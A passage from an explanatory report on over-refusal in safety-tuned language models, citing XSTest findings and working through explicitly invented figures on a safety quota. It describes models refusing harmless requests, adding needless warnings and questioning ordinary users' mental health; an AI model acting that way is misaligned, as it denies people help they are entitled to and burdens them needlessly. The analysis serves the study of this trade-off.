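Adding safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests or give needless warnings. Pham and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Refusals rose noticeably as they added more safety examples, while safety gains slowed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that safer models generally refused more of these questions. Contrasting pairs can reduce the problem, as they did in López-Ávila and colleagues' study of political manipulation.

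The invented figures from the first section show how large this harm can be. If a quota cuts the failure rate on conversations with manic users from 20% to 10%, it prevents 10,000 units of harm per million conversations. Suppose the model also begins to question the mental health of 1% of all other users, or about 10,000 people. If each needless question causes more than one unit of harm, which is equivalent to a spoiled dinner, the quota does more harm than good.

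Over-refusal is also much easier to detect than a missed emergency. In 3,000 random tests, a developer would expect to see about 30 needless questions but probably no manic users. A developer who relies on random tests will therefore see the drawback of the extra safety examples but not their benefit, and may remove too many of them.
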